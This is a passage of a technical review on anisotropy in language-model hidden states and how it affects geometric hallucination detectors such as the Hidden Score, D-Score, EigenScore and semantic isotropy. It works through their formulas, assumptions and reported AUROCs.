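| Kurtosis with | One gain per coordinate | One shared gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 230 | 140 |
| OrthoAdam | 381 | 3.0 |

Separate gains can produce outliers even without ordinary Adam, and removing only one of the two causes leaves the outliers in place. In a small Llama 2-style model, OrthoAdam removed the outliers when used with the new softmax but had practically no effect with the ordinary one. This result fits poorly with Kaul and colleagues' view that outliers and attention to the first token are unrelated problems.

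As with Caples and Neuhaus's model, low kurtosis doesn't rule out a cone that lies away from the coordinate axes. The measurements cover only kurtosis and the largest coordinate values, not mean cosine.

The outliers did cause one clear harm when the models were compressed. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with only 4 bits. A simple method of doing this raised the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578, but raised the modified model's only from 13.3 to 13.6.

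### Necessity and harm

A transformer that can work without the cone isn't necessarily harmed by having it, and a cone that the model needs could still make cosine similarities misleading.

The evidence, which covers one component at a time, suggests that the cone is avoidable. Coupled Adam nearly eliminated the drift of the output embeddings in most models with little effect on prediction, and OrthoAdam and the new softmax did the same for outlier dimensions. The dispersion loss comes closest to testing whether the cone among hidden states is avoidable. It compares only tokens in the same text, but a low mean cosine within texts guarantees a low one across texts. For vectors of length 1, the mean cosine is the squared length of the mean vector, and the squared length of the overall mean can't exceed the average squared length of the separate texts' means.

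Reducing a cone is weaker evidence than training a model without one. The missing experiment is to train a language model from scratch with an isotropy term and report its perplexity along with the mean cosine and IsoScore of every layer. Mamba models have more even variance, and their hidden states compress about as well as Pythia's, which suggests that language modelling itself doesn't require uneven variance. But Mamba models aren't transformers, so they can't show that a transformer doesn't need it.

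Anisotropy harms some uses of the vectors more than others. It can badly degrade raw cosine comparisons and simple 4-bit compression, while a trained classifier can ignore a shared offset and may even benefit from uneven variance. Spreading hidden states during language-model training brings small gains, which suggest that anisotropy hurts performance modestly there. The losses from forcing isotropy during fine-tuning are consistent with this, because removing a geometry from a finished model can hurt performance even if learning that geometry wasn't useful.

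## Can the hidden states of a single answer show that it is false?

The cone is a property of tokens drawn from a whole corpus, but detectors of false answers work with much smaller sets of vectors. Some use the hidden states of all the tokens in one answer. Others sample several answers to the same question, represent each answer by one vector and measure how far apart the vectors are. A claim about one of these sets may not hold for another.

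A cone that contains the hidden states of every text can't distinguish true answers from false ones. It can still affect a detector that uses the hidden states of a single answer, because each token's hidden state includes the offset common to the corpus as well as a part that comes from the answer's topic. If false answers differ geometrically from true ones, the difference must be in how their tokens' hidden states are arranged inside the cone, or in a change to the offset itself.

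### Volume and the number of directions

To compute what they call the Hidden Score, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, run a prompt and its finished answer through a language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer. They take the hidden states at one layer as the columns of a matrix H, with one column for each of the m tokens, and compute

Hidden Score = (2/m) Σ log σ_i,

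where the σ_i are the singular values of H, without centring. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, interpret this as the logarithm of a volume, that of a slanted box whose edges are the token vectors. The box is large if the vectors are long and point in very different directions. A higher score means greater suspicion.

Sriramanan and colleagues divide by m to remove the explicit effect of text length, but the score can still depend on length. Each new token multiplies the volume by its distance from the space that the earlier tokens span, so the score is twice the average logarithm of that distance. Later tokens in a long text have more earlier tokens to resemble, so their distances tend to be smaller and the average tends to fall.

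Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count directions instead of measuring a volume. Their score is the number of singular values within a factor τ of the largest:

D_τ = number of i for which σ_1/σ_i ≤ τ.

If the singular values are 50, 20, 4 and 1 and τ is 20, the ratios of the largest value to each are 1, 2.5, 12.5 and 50. Three of these are below τ, so the D-Score is 3. (The paper's introduction reverses the inequality, but the formal definition is correct.) Doubling the length of every vector leaves the D-Score unchanged but raises the Hidden Score by 2 log 2, about 1.4.

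The reasoning behind the D-Score is that the hidden states of a well-supported text vary along a few dominant directions. When a text contradicts something the model has learned, the hidden states may also have to represent the contrary evidence or the lack of support, which could take extra directions. Raimondi and colleagues write the matrix as a coherent part S plus a conflict part C and prove that

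D_τ(S + C) ≥ D_τ(S) + q,

where q is the number of singular values of C that are at least σ_1(S)/τ. The proof assumes that no singular value of C exceeds the largest one of S, and that the two parts are orthogonal.

The orthogonality assumption is strict. The proof requires the coherent and conflict parts to have both perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states and perpendicular patterns across the tokens. A text of T tokens allows only T independent patterns. If the token vectors in the coherent part are linearly independent, as vectors for different tokens in thousands of dimensions usually are, they use up all T patterns, and no conflict part can meet the condition.

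Without orthogonality, a conflict can lower the score. If the coherent part has singular values of 20, 2 and 1, its D-Score at τ = 20 is 3. If the conflict doubles only the first value, the ratio of the largest value to the smallest rises from 20 to 40, which exceeds τ, and the score falls to 2. Raimondi and colleagues call the orthogonality assumption idealised and present their result as a sufficient condition, not a full model of how hallucinations appear in hidden states. They also acknowledge that long, diverse or complex texts could have high scores without containing falsehoods.

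### How well the D-Score detects hallucinations

Both papers use FAVA-Annotation and RAGTruth, two collections of model-written texts in which human annotators marked the errors. The marked passages are factual errors in FAVA-Annotation and claims that the supplied documents don't support in RAGTruth. A text counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage. The table gives AUROCs for three models given these texts as input, using only the summaries from RAGTruth.

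| Model | FAVA, Hidden Score | FAVA, D-Score | RAGTruth, Hidden Score | RAGTruth, D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The D-Score is better than the Hidden Score in every row, but both are weak. At a threshold that flags about 5% of the sound FAVA texts, the D-Score flags 13% to 18% of the hallucinated ones. If one answer in ten were hallucinated, a detector that flagged 18% of them at this threshold would flag 18 hallucinated and 45 sound answers in every thousand.

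The results would probably be worse on new texts, because Raimondi and colleagues report results for each model's best layer, which they chose using the evaluation data. Their percentages are consistent with a FAVA set of 167 hallucinated and 167 sound texts. On a set of that size, the AUROC of a score unrelated to hallucination has a standard error of about 0.03, and the highest AUROC among ten independent scores of this kind would average about 0.55. Choosing the best layer is therefore unlikely to fully explain AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, but it could have inflated them. On FAVA with Llama-3, neighbouring layers and values of τ gave similar AUROCs, so that result doesn't depend on one particular setting.

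The comparison with simpler detectors is less reliable. For FAVA, the paper lists identical AUROCs for Llama-2 and Llama-3 on three scores that use only the model's output probabilities: perplexity (0.5322), the average entropy of the predictions (0.5380) and the highest average entropy in any stretch of text (0.5690). Results from two models with different vocabularies and training are very unlikely to match to four decimal places on all three scores. The same duplication appears in earlier results by Sriramanan and colleagues, so the paper probably repeats a copying error from there. The duplication doesn't affect the D-Score's own figures, but the baselines for at least one model are probably wrong.

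The two papers also seem to have used different samples for Llama-2 on RAGTruth. The Hidden Score's percentages fit a set of 442 texts, and the D-Score's percentages fit a set of 482. The gap between 0.54 and 0.57 is small enough that the difference in samples could matter.

The D-Score tables also leave out the best detector that Sriramanan and colleagues tested on FAVA, the Attention Score. It averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, so it uses attention weights instead of the geometry of hidden states. It scored 0.72 with Llama-2, 0.68 with Llama-3 and 0.72 with Vicuna, higher than the D-Score with all three models. However, it scored only 0.54 with Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth summaries written by that same model.

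Raimondi and colleagues intend the D-Score only for errors that the model has the knowledge to recognise. To test this, they asked each model whether each FAVA text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to flag. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with Llama-3 and from 0.64 to 0.65 with Vicuna, but stayed at 0.63 with Llama-2. They conclude that much of the D-Score's error comes from hallucinations that the models can't recognise. The evidence for this is weak, because the only sizeable gain, with Llama-3, was measured on 118 texts, and the standard error of an AUROC on that many texts is about 0.05 or more.

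Another result from Sriramanan and colleagues casts more doubt on the general idea. They tested 500 examples from FAVA's training data, in which another language model had inserted errors into correct passages, so the hallucinated and sound texts were otherwise much alike. The Hidden Score with Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, while the best of the three output-based scores reached 0.77. Inserted errors may make a text less probable in ways that natural errors don't, which would favour the output-based scores. But if contradictions reliably enlarged the volume, the Hidden Score should have detected them here too.

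### How the cone changes the count

Because H isn't centred, the offset that all tokens share contributes to its singular values. Take a text of 100 tokens whose vectors again combine a shared part, here of length c, with an individual part of length 1. If the individual parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part, the largest singular value is

σ_1 = √(1 + 100c²),

and the other 99 are all equal to 1. The next table compares a wide and a narrow cone.

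| | Shared part of length 1 | Shared part of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| σ_1 divided by any other singular value | 10 | 30 |
| D-Score at τ = 20 | 100 | 1 |
| D-Score at τ = 20, after centring | 99 | 99 |
| Hidden Score | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The D-Score falls from 100 to 1 although the differences between the tokens haven't changed. The example doesn't depend on whether the text is true. After centring, the two cases get the same score, and Raimondi and colleagues mention centred matrices as a possible extension. The Hidden Score hardly changes, because the drift affects only one of the 100 logarithms it averages.

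In real texts, the singular values fall off gradually, so the D-Score wouldn't jump so abruptly. The cone still limits it. Raimondi and colleagues prove that the D-Score can't exceed τ² times the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For vectors of equal length with a mean cosine of ρ, the stable rank is at most 1/ρ, so

D_τ ≤ τ²/ρ.

At τ = 5, a text with a mean cosine of 0.9 can't score above 27, however long it is. At a mean cosine of 0.5, the limit is 50.

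A very long first-token vector, like those *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found in the middle layers of several models, would affect the count even more. Suppose the first vector of a 100-token text has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The largest singular value is then at least 1,000, and the second is at most about 10. At τ = 20, the D-Score is 1 regardless of the text's content. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether the D-Score carries any information about the text.

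Text length also changes the count. In the example, the ratio for a text of T tokens is √(1 + Tc²), so at τ = 20 all the singular values count as long as Tc² is at most 399. With a mean cosine of 0.5, a text of 200 tokens scores 200 and one of 500 tokens scores 1. With a mean cosine of 0.9, the score falls from 44 to 1 when the text grows from 44 to 45 tokens. A longer text can score higher or lower, depending on the cone and on τ.

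Longer texts are also more likely to contain a marked error. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing one, a text of 5 sentences has a 23% chance of counting as hallucinated and a text of 20 sentences has a 64% chance. A score that only tracked length could therefore have an AUROC well above 0.5. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length can influence the score and leave a comparison of texts of similar length to future work.

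### Do false answers spread out or collapse?

Researchers who use the geometry of a single answer don't agree on what a false answer should look like.

| Source | Quantity | Expected in a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sriramanan and colleagues | Volume of prompt and answer tokens | Larger |
| Raimondi and colleagues | Number of strong directions | Larger |
| *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations* | Average log singular value, centred | Smaller |
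| *D2HScore* | Distance of answer tokens from their centre | Smaller |
| Oblovatny and colleagues, earlier version | Distance between prompt and answer tokens | Smaller |
| Oblovatny and colleagues, revised version | Distance between prompt and answer tokens | Larger |
| *EigenTrack* | Distance of the spectrum from pure noise | Smaller |

Some of these expectations are compatible because they concern different quantities, but the first and third rows conflict directly. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the Hidden Score by centring the hidden states, and treats high values as a sign of complete and reliable representations. Centring alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, since the Hidden Score barely depends on the offset that the hidden states share. The paper also treats weak attention of tokens to themselves as a warning sign,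 whereas Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with tokens attending more strongly to themselves.

If researchers decide after seeing the data whether high or low scores indicate a false answer, they can turn an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore better evidence for a theory if they used the theory to choose the direction beforehand.

### The case for collapse

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, expect the tokens of a hallucinated answer to be too similar to one another. They argue that each token in a faithful answer contributes its own information, so the hidden states should be varied. For each layer, they find the centre c of the answer's T hidden states and compute the average distance from it:

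dispersion = (1/T) Σ ‖h_t − c‖.

They then average this over all layers. The second part of the method tracks the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token and measures how far their average hidden state moves from one layer to the next. They call this movement drift, which is different from the shared offset from the origin. A faithful answer should show more movement, as the model refines its main ideas. To get the final score, they put both parts on a common scale and weight them equally.

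On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the dispersion of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.74 when low dispersion was treated as a sign of error. The movement of the hidden states between layers had an AUROC of 0.76. Across four other models, the combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 on the same problems and from 0.63 to 0.76 on questions about scientific theorems. The highest value was 0.98, for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs that answered reading-comprehension questions. But those errors were easy to detect, since the probabilities of the model's chosen tokens alone gave 0.92.

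These tests labelled an answer as hallucinated if it didn't exactly match the correct one, so an arithmetic error counted as a hallucination, although it may have little in common with an invented fact in a biography. Such differences between tasks could explain some of the disagreement over direction.

The dispersion subtracts the centre of the answer, so an offset shared by all the tokens doesn't affect it, but it does depend on the length of the vectors. Ding, Zhu and colleagues average raw distances over layers, so layers with longer vectors count more. In the three models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, the vectors grew longer from layer to layer. If the same is true of the models that Ding, Zhu and colleagues used, the score mostly reflects the late layers. Very short answers also get lower values, because the centre is computed from the same few tokens. For unrelated tokens, the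 typical distance from the centre is 71% of its value in a very long answer when there are two tokens, and 95% when there are ten.

A false answer can have both low dispersion and a high D-Score. Suppose the centred hidden states of a sound answer have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along 99 others, while those of a false answer have a variance of 1 along all 100. The sound answer's tokens are typically about 14 units from their centre, and the false answer's about 10. But at τ = 5, the sound answer has a centred D-Score of 1 and the false one 100. The two answers differ only along the direction that carries most of the sound answer's variation. Both papers could therefore be right about the same texts, though each measured only one of the two quantities.

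### Distance from the prompt

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare an answer with the documents it should rest on. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the system first retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The method treats the vectors for the prompt tokens as one set and those for the answer tokens as another. The distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in squared form is

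MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are prompt tokens, y and y′ are answer tokens, and k measures the similarity between two vectors. The result is about 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as they separate. Because k depends only on the difference between two vectors, an offset shared by the prompt and the answer cancels out.

In the earlier version of the paper, hallucinated answers were closer to the prompt than other answers. Oblovatny and colleagues called this counterintuitive and suggested that the model may rephrase the context instead of reasoning about it. In the revised version, hallucinated answers are farther from the prompt, and the researchers now attribute this to the new information in those answers. Both explanations are plausible, but they predict opposite results.

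Both versions nevertheless report successful detection with the same models and largely the same data. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.77 in the earlier version to 0.69 in the revised version on RAGTruth questions, from 0.64 to 0.60 on RAGTruth summaries, and from 0.97 to 0.93 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. If the revised version had used the same distance but interpreted it the opposite way, its AUROCs would have been below 0.5.

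The selection of attention heads may explain how both versions could succeed. The method uses the outputs of individual heads, not the hidden states of whole layers, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. In the revised version, Oblovatny and colleagues use labelled examples to rank the heads by how much farther hallucinated answers are from the prompt than sound ones, and keep at most six. This procedure would find heads with the desired pattern even if most heads showed the opposite one. Testing on separate data shows that the chosen heads carry a real signal, but it doesn't show that false answers generally lie farther from the prompt.

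In the earlier version, the signal also depended on choosing attention heads. When Oblovatny and colleagues used whole layers instead, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, dropped from 0.89 to 0.61. It dropped from 0.74 to 0.66 on the RAGTruth questions but stayed at 0.68 on the RAGTruth summaries.

The revised version also replaces the raw distance score with one minus a p-value. The p-value is the share of 2,048 random reweightings of the tokens that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. Oblovatny and colleagues made this change so that scores could be compared across texts of different lengths. But when there is a real difference, the p-value shrinks as the sample grows, and prompts and answers nearly always differ somewhat. A long answer can therefore get a higher score than a short one that is equally far from its prompt.

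For Mistral-7B, the method had an advantage over a simple alternative only on SQuAD. A score based on the entropy of the model's predictions reached 0.68 on the RAGTruth questions and 0.60 on the summaries, about the same as the distance, but only 0.75 on SQuAD. The revised paper also tested LLM-Check, which had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.50 on these three datasets with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. LLM-Check includes several scores, so these results are a reason for caution about the approach in general, but they don't establish how well the Hidden Score itself works.

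### Comparison with random noise

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, compare hidden states with random noise. If N vectors in d dimensions consist of independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of s², their covariance matrix has a predictable set of nonzero eigenvalues. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, these lie approximately between

s²(1 − √q)² and s²(1 + √q)², with q = d/N.

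With 50 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the largest of these eigenvalues should be only about 1.6 times the smallest. An eigenvalue far above this range indicates structure. Ettori and colleagues expect structure to weaken when a model hallucinates, moving the eigenvalues closer to those of noise. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) applies the same law to compress neural networks by keeping the directions that stand out from noise.

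Their measurements partly fit this prediction. During hallucinated answers, the eigenvalues had higher entropy, meaning a more even spread, and were closer to the noise law. But the sum of the leading eigenvalues was also larger, which Ettori and colleagues interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions. Variance can't easily become both more concentrated and more even. A simpler interpretation is that the total variance rose. If the eigenvalues change from 8, 1 and 1 to 12, 9 and 9, the largest grows, but its share of the total falls from 80% to 40%.

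The cone also undermines the noise comparison. Ettori and colleagues assume that layer normalisation centres hidden states, giving them a mean near zero. But neither layer normalisation nor RMSNorm, which Llama and Mistral use, subtracts the mean vector across tokens. Their method doesn't subtract it either, so an offset shared by the tokens appears as a large leading eigenvalue. For 50 tokens with a mean cosine of 0.8, that eigenvalue would be about 200 times as large as the others, whether the answer was true or false.

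*EigenTrack* computes 22 statistics of the eigenvalues over a moving window of tokens and feeds them to a small recurrent network trained on labelled answers. The network can learn whether high or low values of a statistic indicate a false answer, so its decisions don't depend on the noise theory. With the best type of recurrent network, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models. This is far above the D-Score's AUROC, but the D-Score involves no trained classifier, and the two methods used different data.

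The main reason for caution is how the answers were labeled. For each passage, Ettori and colleagues asked the model either the question that belonged to it or an unrelated question written by another model. They labeled answers to the first kind factual and answers to the second kind hallucinated, using a language model to judge consistency. A classifier could do well by detecting that the question doesn't match the passage. The AUROC rose steeply within the first few generated tokens, which they present as early detection of hallucination. But it would also rise early if the hidden states reflected only the mismatch, which is present before the model starts answering.

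## Does disagreement among several sampled answers show that they are false?

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, two samples agree at least 81% of the time. If ten answers are equally likely, two samples agree 10% of the time. Made-up answers should therefore vary more across samples than answers based on learned facts. If so, a wide spread among the answers' vectors is a warning that they may be false.

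*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) supports this premise for small models, whose hallucinated answers were less alike than their genuine ones. This difference appeared in the distribution of a group of answers and could not be seen from the position of any single answer.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled K = 10 answers to each question and represented each answer by the hidden state of its last token in the model's middle layer. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Z, they computed

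C = Zᵀ J Z,

where J subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates. C is a 10 × 10 table of dot products between answers. Their detector, EigenScore, is

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σ log λ_i.

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of C + αI, and α = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite when answers are identical. A higher score means the answers disagree more, so the method treats them as more likely to be hallucinated.

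Chen and colleagues call C a covariance matrix, but J does not subtract the mean of the ten answers, so C keeps whatever the answers share, including the offset due to the model's cone. As with the Hidden Score, this offset has little effect on an average of logarithms.

Two examples from LLaMA-7B show how the score behaves. When asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, the model answered "electors" every time. Nine eigenvalues stayed at the floor of 0.001, and the score was −2.63 (the published scores use base-10 logarithms). When the model was asked where the body best absorbs iron, its answers named the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue, and the score rose to −1.40. The best threshold, −1.74, lies between these two scores.

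Differences in wording also raise the score. When asked from whom the United States won its independence, the model answered "Britain", "England" or "Great Britain". These answers scored −2.23, still below the threshold for flagging, whereas a detector based on shared wording wrongly flagged the answer. EigenScore depends more on whether answers differ at all than on how much they differ, because raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds only 0.1.

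Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on CoQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real search queries) and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if its embedding, computed by a separate encoder, had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the reference answer. EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. It beat perplexity, an entropy measure and a measure of shared wording on every dataset except TriviaQA, where perplexity did slightly better.

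These results include a second step that limits extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer, because Chen and colleagues suspected that such values make a model repeat a wrong answer. Limiting them raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, so there is little evidence that extreme values are a major cause of repeated errors.

A later test with newer models was much less favourable to EigenScore. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over eight question-answering datasets, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.64, depending on the model. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

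The set-up may explain part of the drop. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten and averaged each answer's token vectors instead of taking the last one. Chen and colleagues had found that both choices weaken the score. In addition, two of the eight datasets were multiple-choice. EigenScore did better on mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.82. Its 2024 results are still best read as showing what it achieved with older models in a favourable set-up.

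### Effective rank across answers and layers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, replace the log-determinant with effective rank. They take the last token's hidden state from m_1 answers at m_2 layers each, put all m_1 × m_2 vectors into one matrix, and apply the RankMe formula to it without centring.

The result only loosely matches the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. Ten vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 5.8 if every pair has a cosine of 0.9, but only 2 if they consist of two perpendicular vectors that each occur five times. Ten paraphrases could therefore count as more meanings than two contradictory answers, each repeated five times.

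The tests sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. The table gives average AUROCs over the four datasets. Semantic entropy, an established alternative, uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning and then measures how evenly the answers are divided among the groups.

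| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

On individual datasets, effective rank had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.86. It had the highest AUROC of six detectors in 8 of 12 comparisons, but its margins over EigenScore are too small to show that it is a better measure. It took 9.5 seconds per question, including answer generation, compared with 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy.

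Although the method can combine layers, the main experiments used only the middle layer. Using five middle layers lowered the average AUROC for Llama-2-7B from 0.764 to 0.760. Sampling more answers per question raised the average slightly, to 0.779 with 15 answers and 0.783 with 20. With that many answers, the choice of layers changed the average by less than 0.003. The method's success therefore comes from comparing answers, not from combining layers. A version that compared the layers of a single answer had an AUROC of about 0.57.

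The sampling temperature matters much more. It is the number by which a model divides its logits before the softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes choices more random. With Mistral-7B, the best version of effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but only 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2. Uncertain answers are harder to tell from well-known ones when the temperature is so low that both hardly vary, or so high that both vary.

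### Semantic isotropy

Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, applied the same idea to answers of several hundred words. They pass each of N answers through a separate embedding model, scale the resulting vectors to length 1, and collect the cosines between all pairs in an N × N matrix. Dividing the matrix by N makes its eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1. The semantic isotropy score is their entropy, divided by its largest possible value:

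semantic isotropy = −Σ λ_i log λ_i / log N.

The score is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all perpendicular. For ten answers with the same cosine ρ between every pair, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9ρ)/10 and the other nine are each (1 − ρ)/10. At ρ = 0.9, the first is 0.91 and the others are 0.01 each. Their entropy is 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50, which is divided by the natural log of 10 (2.303) to give a score of 0.22. At ρ = 0.5, the first is 0.55, the others are 0.05 each, and the score is 0.73.

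This score compares the meanings of a few answers to one prompt, as represented by another model. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the model that wrote the answers has isotropic hidden states. The score can be high if the answers disagree or low if they agree, whether the generator's hidden states are isotropic or lie in a very narrow cone. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for generators whose hidden states are not public.

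The cone that does matter is the embedding model's. Suppose that an embedding model adds the same offset to every text, and that this offset makes up 70% of each vector's squared length. A cosine of ρ then becomes 0.7 + 0.3ρ, which compresses the score:

| Cosine without the offset | Score | Cosine with the offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
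| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

*E5 large* is one such model. Its Hugging Face model card gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.0 for its cosines, which fits the mean of 0.70 that Parupudi measured. According to the card, the cosines fall in this range because the contrastive loss used for training has a low τ of 0.01. With τ this small, even a gap of 0.05 between two cosines changes the loss a lot, so the model can reach a low loss without spreading its vectors widely. In the online discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a developer of E5 says that the low τ improved the ranking of texts in preliminary experiments.

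Compression does not necessarily make the detector worse. In the example, it preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC would not change. But a threshold chosen for one embedding model can be useless for another. A score of 0.30 would indicate fairly close agreement without the offset, but substantial disagreement when the offset is present.

Subtracting the embedding model's average vector over many unrelated texts would restore the range. If the mean of the ten answers were subtracted instead, it would remove the signal. In the equal-cosine example, nine equal eigenvalues would remain, and the score would be log 9/log 10, or about 0.95, for every ρ below 1.

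Another way to handle compressed cosines is to magnify small differences. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, attached the question to each of ten short answers, embedded them with BGE-large and computed a similarity for each pair:

w_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / 2σ²).

They then computed an entropy from these similarities. For vectors of length 1, ‖e_i − e_j‖² is 2(1 − cosine). With σ = 0.7, cosines of 0.99 and 0.95 give similarities of 0.98 and 0.90, which are hard to tell apart. With σ = 0.1, the same cosines give 0.37 and 0.007.

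The smallest σ tested, 0.1, worked best for all six generator models. The average AUROC over five datasets and six models was 0.79 at σ = 0.1 and 0.75 at σ = 0.7. The 0.79 may be slightly too high because σ was chosen on the same datasets used for evaluation. Semantic entropy did practically as well. On arithmetic problems, the method was no better, and usually slightly worse, than an otherwise identical one that used a second language model to compare meanings. A plausible reason is that sentences containing different numbers can have very similar embeddings.

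Measuring the spread of answer embeddings can still work when counting matching answers fails. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested two such measures with Gemini. For audio questions, both had AUROCs of about 0.67, while the share of samples that agreed with one another did worse than guessing.

### Results on long answers

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini for texts of about 500 words on 1,000 topics from TriviaQA and 182 people from a set of biographies. They also asked Llama and Phi for texts of the same length on 509 books. They sampled up to 20 answers per TriviaQA topic and 10 per person or book, at a temperature of 0.7.

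They labeled the texts with GPT-4.1 Mini, which split each one into short segments and compared each segment with a reference document from Wikipedia. A text's factuality is the share of its segments that the document supports, so a true statement missing from the document counts as false. To check the labels, they had three stronger models label samples of the texts five times each. The majority labels matched the originals for 76% to 91% of segments. No humans checked these labels.

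The main measure was R², the share of between-topic variation in factuality that a linear fit to the score explains. The table compares two of the 13 embedding models with EigenScore and the best of eight existing detectors.

| Topics | Generator | EigenScore | Best existing detector | Isotropy, Nomic v1 | Isotropy, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
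| TriviaQA | Phi 3.5 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | – | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Biographies | Llama 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Biographies | Phi 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Biographies | GPT-4.1 Mini | – | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Books | Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Books | Phi 3.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With Nomic v1, a small open embedding model, semantic isotropy beat every existing detector in all eight settings. But with 5 of the 13 embedding models in the full results, it explained less than perplexity did for Llama's texts on TriviaQA topics. This contradicts Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that it beat every existing detector with every embedding model. The choice of embedding model mattered much less for the biographies.

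The advantage on biographies also holds with labels from FactScore, an older method that breaks each text into about 100 separate facts. With Nomic v1, R² rose to 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Phi and 0.55 for GPT-4.1 Mini. LUQ, the best existing detector, reached 0.66, 0.37 and 0.19 by checking the statements in each answer against the other answers.

EigenScore's poor results probably come from its vectors rather than its formula. For Phi's texts on TriviaQA topics, Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried a similar formula, the log-determinant of the cosine matrix, with vectors from eight embedding models. It explained between 23% and 43% of the variation, close to the results of their entropy formula, while EigenScore explained almost nothing. EigenScore uses the last token's vector, which may represent little of the rest of a 500-word text. Nomic v1 also gave only a weak signal when they used its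 last token's vector instead of the average over all tokens.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether the score could separate topics with an average factuality above 50% from the rest. The AUROC was about 0.95 for Phi's texts about books and 0.90 for Llama's biographies, and lower in some other settings. These figures are not comparable with EigenScore's 0.77 to 0.84, which come from judging individual short answers. Semantic isotropy gives one score to a whole set of answers, so it can identify topics on which a model is unreliable, but it can't identify which answers or sentences are false.

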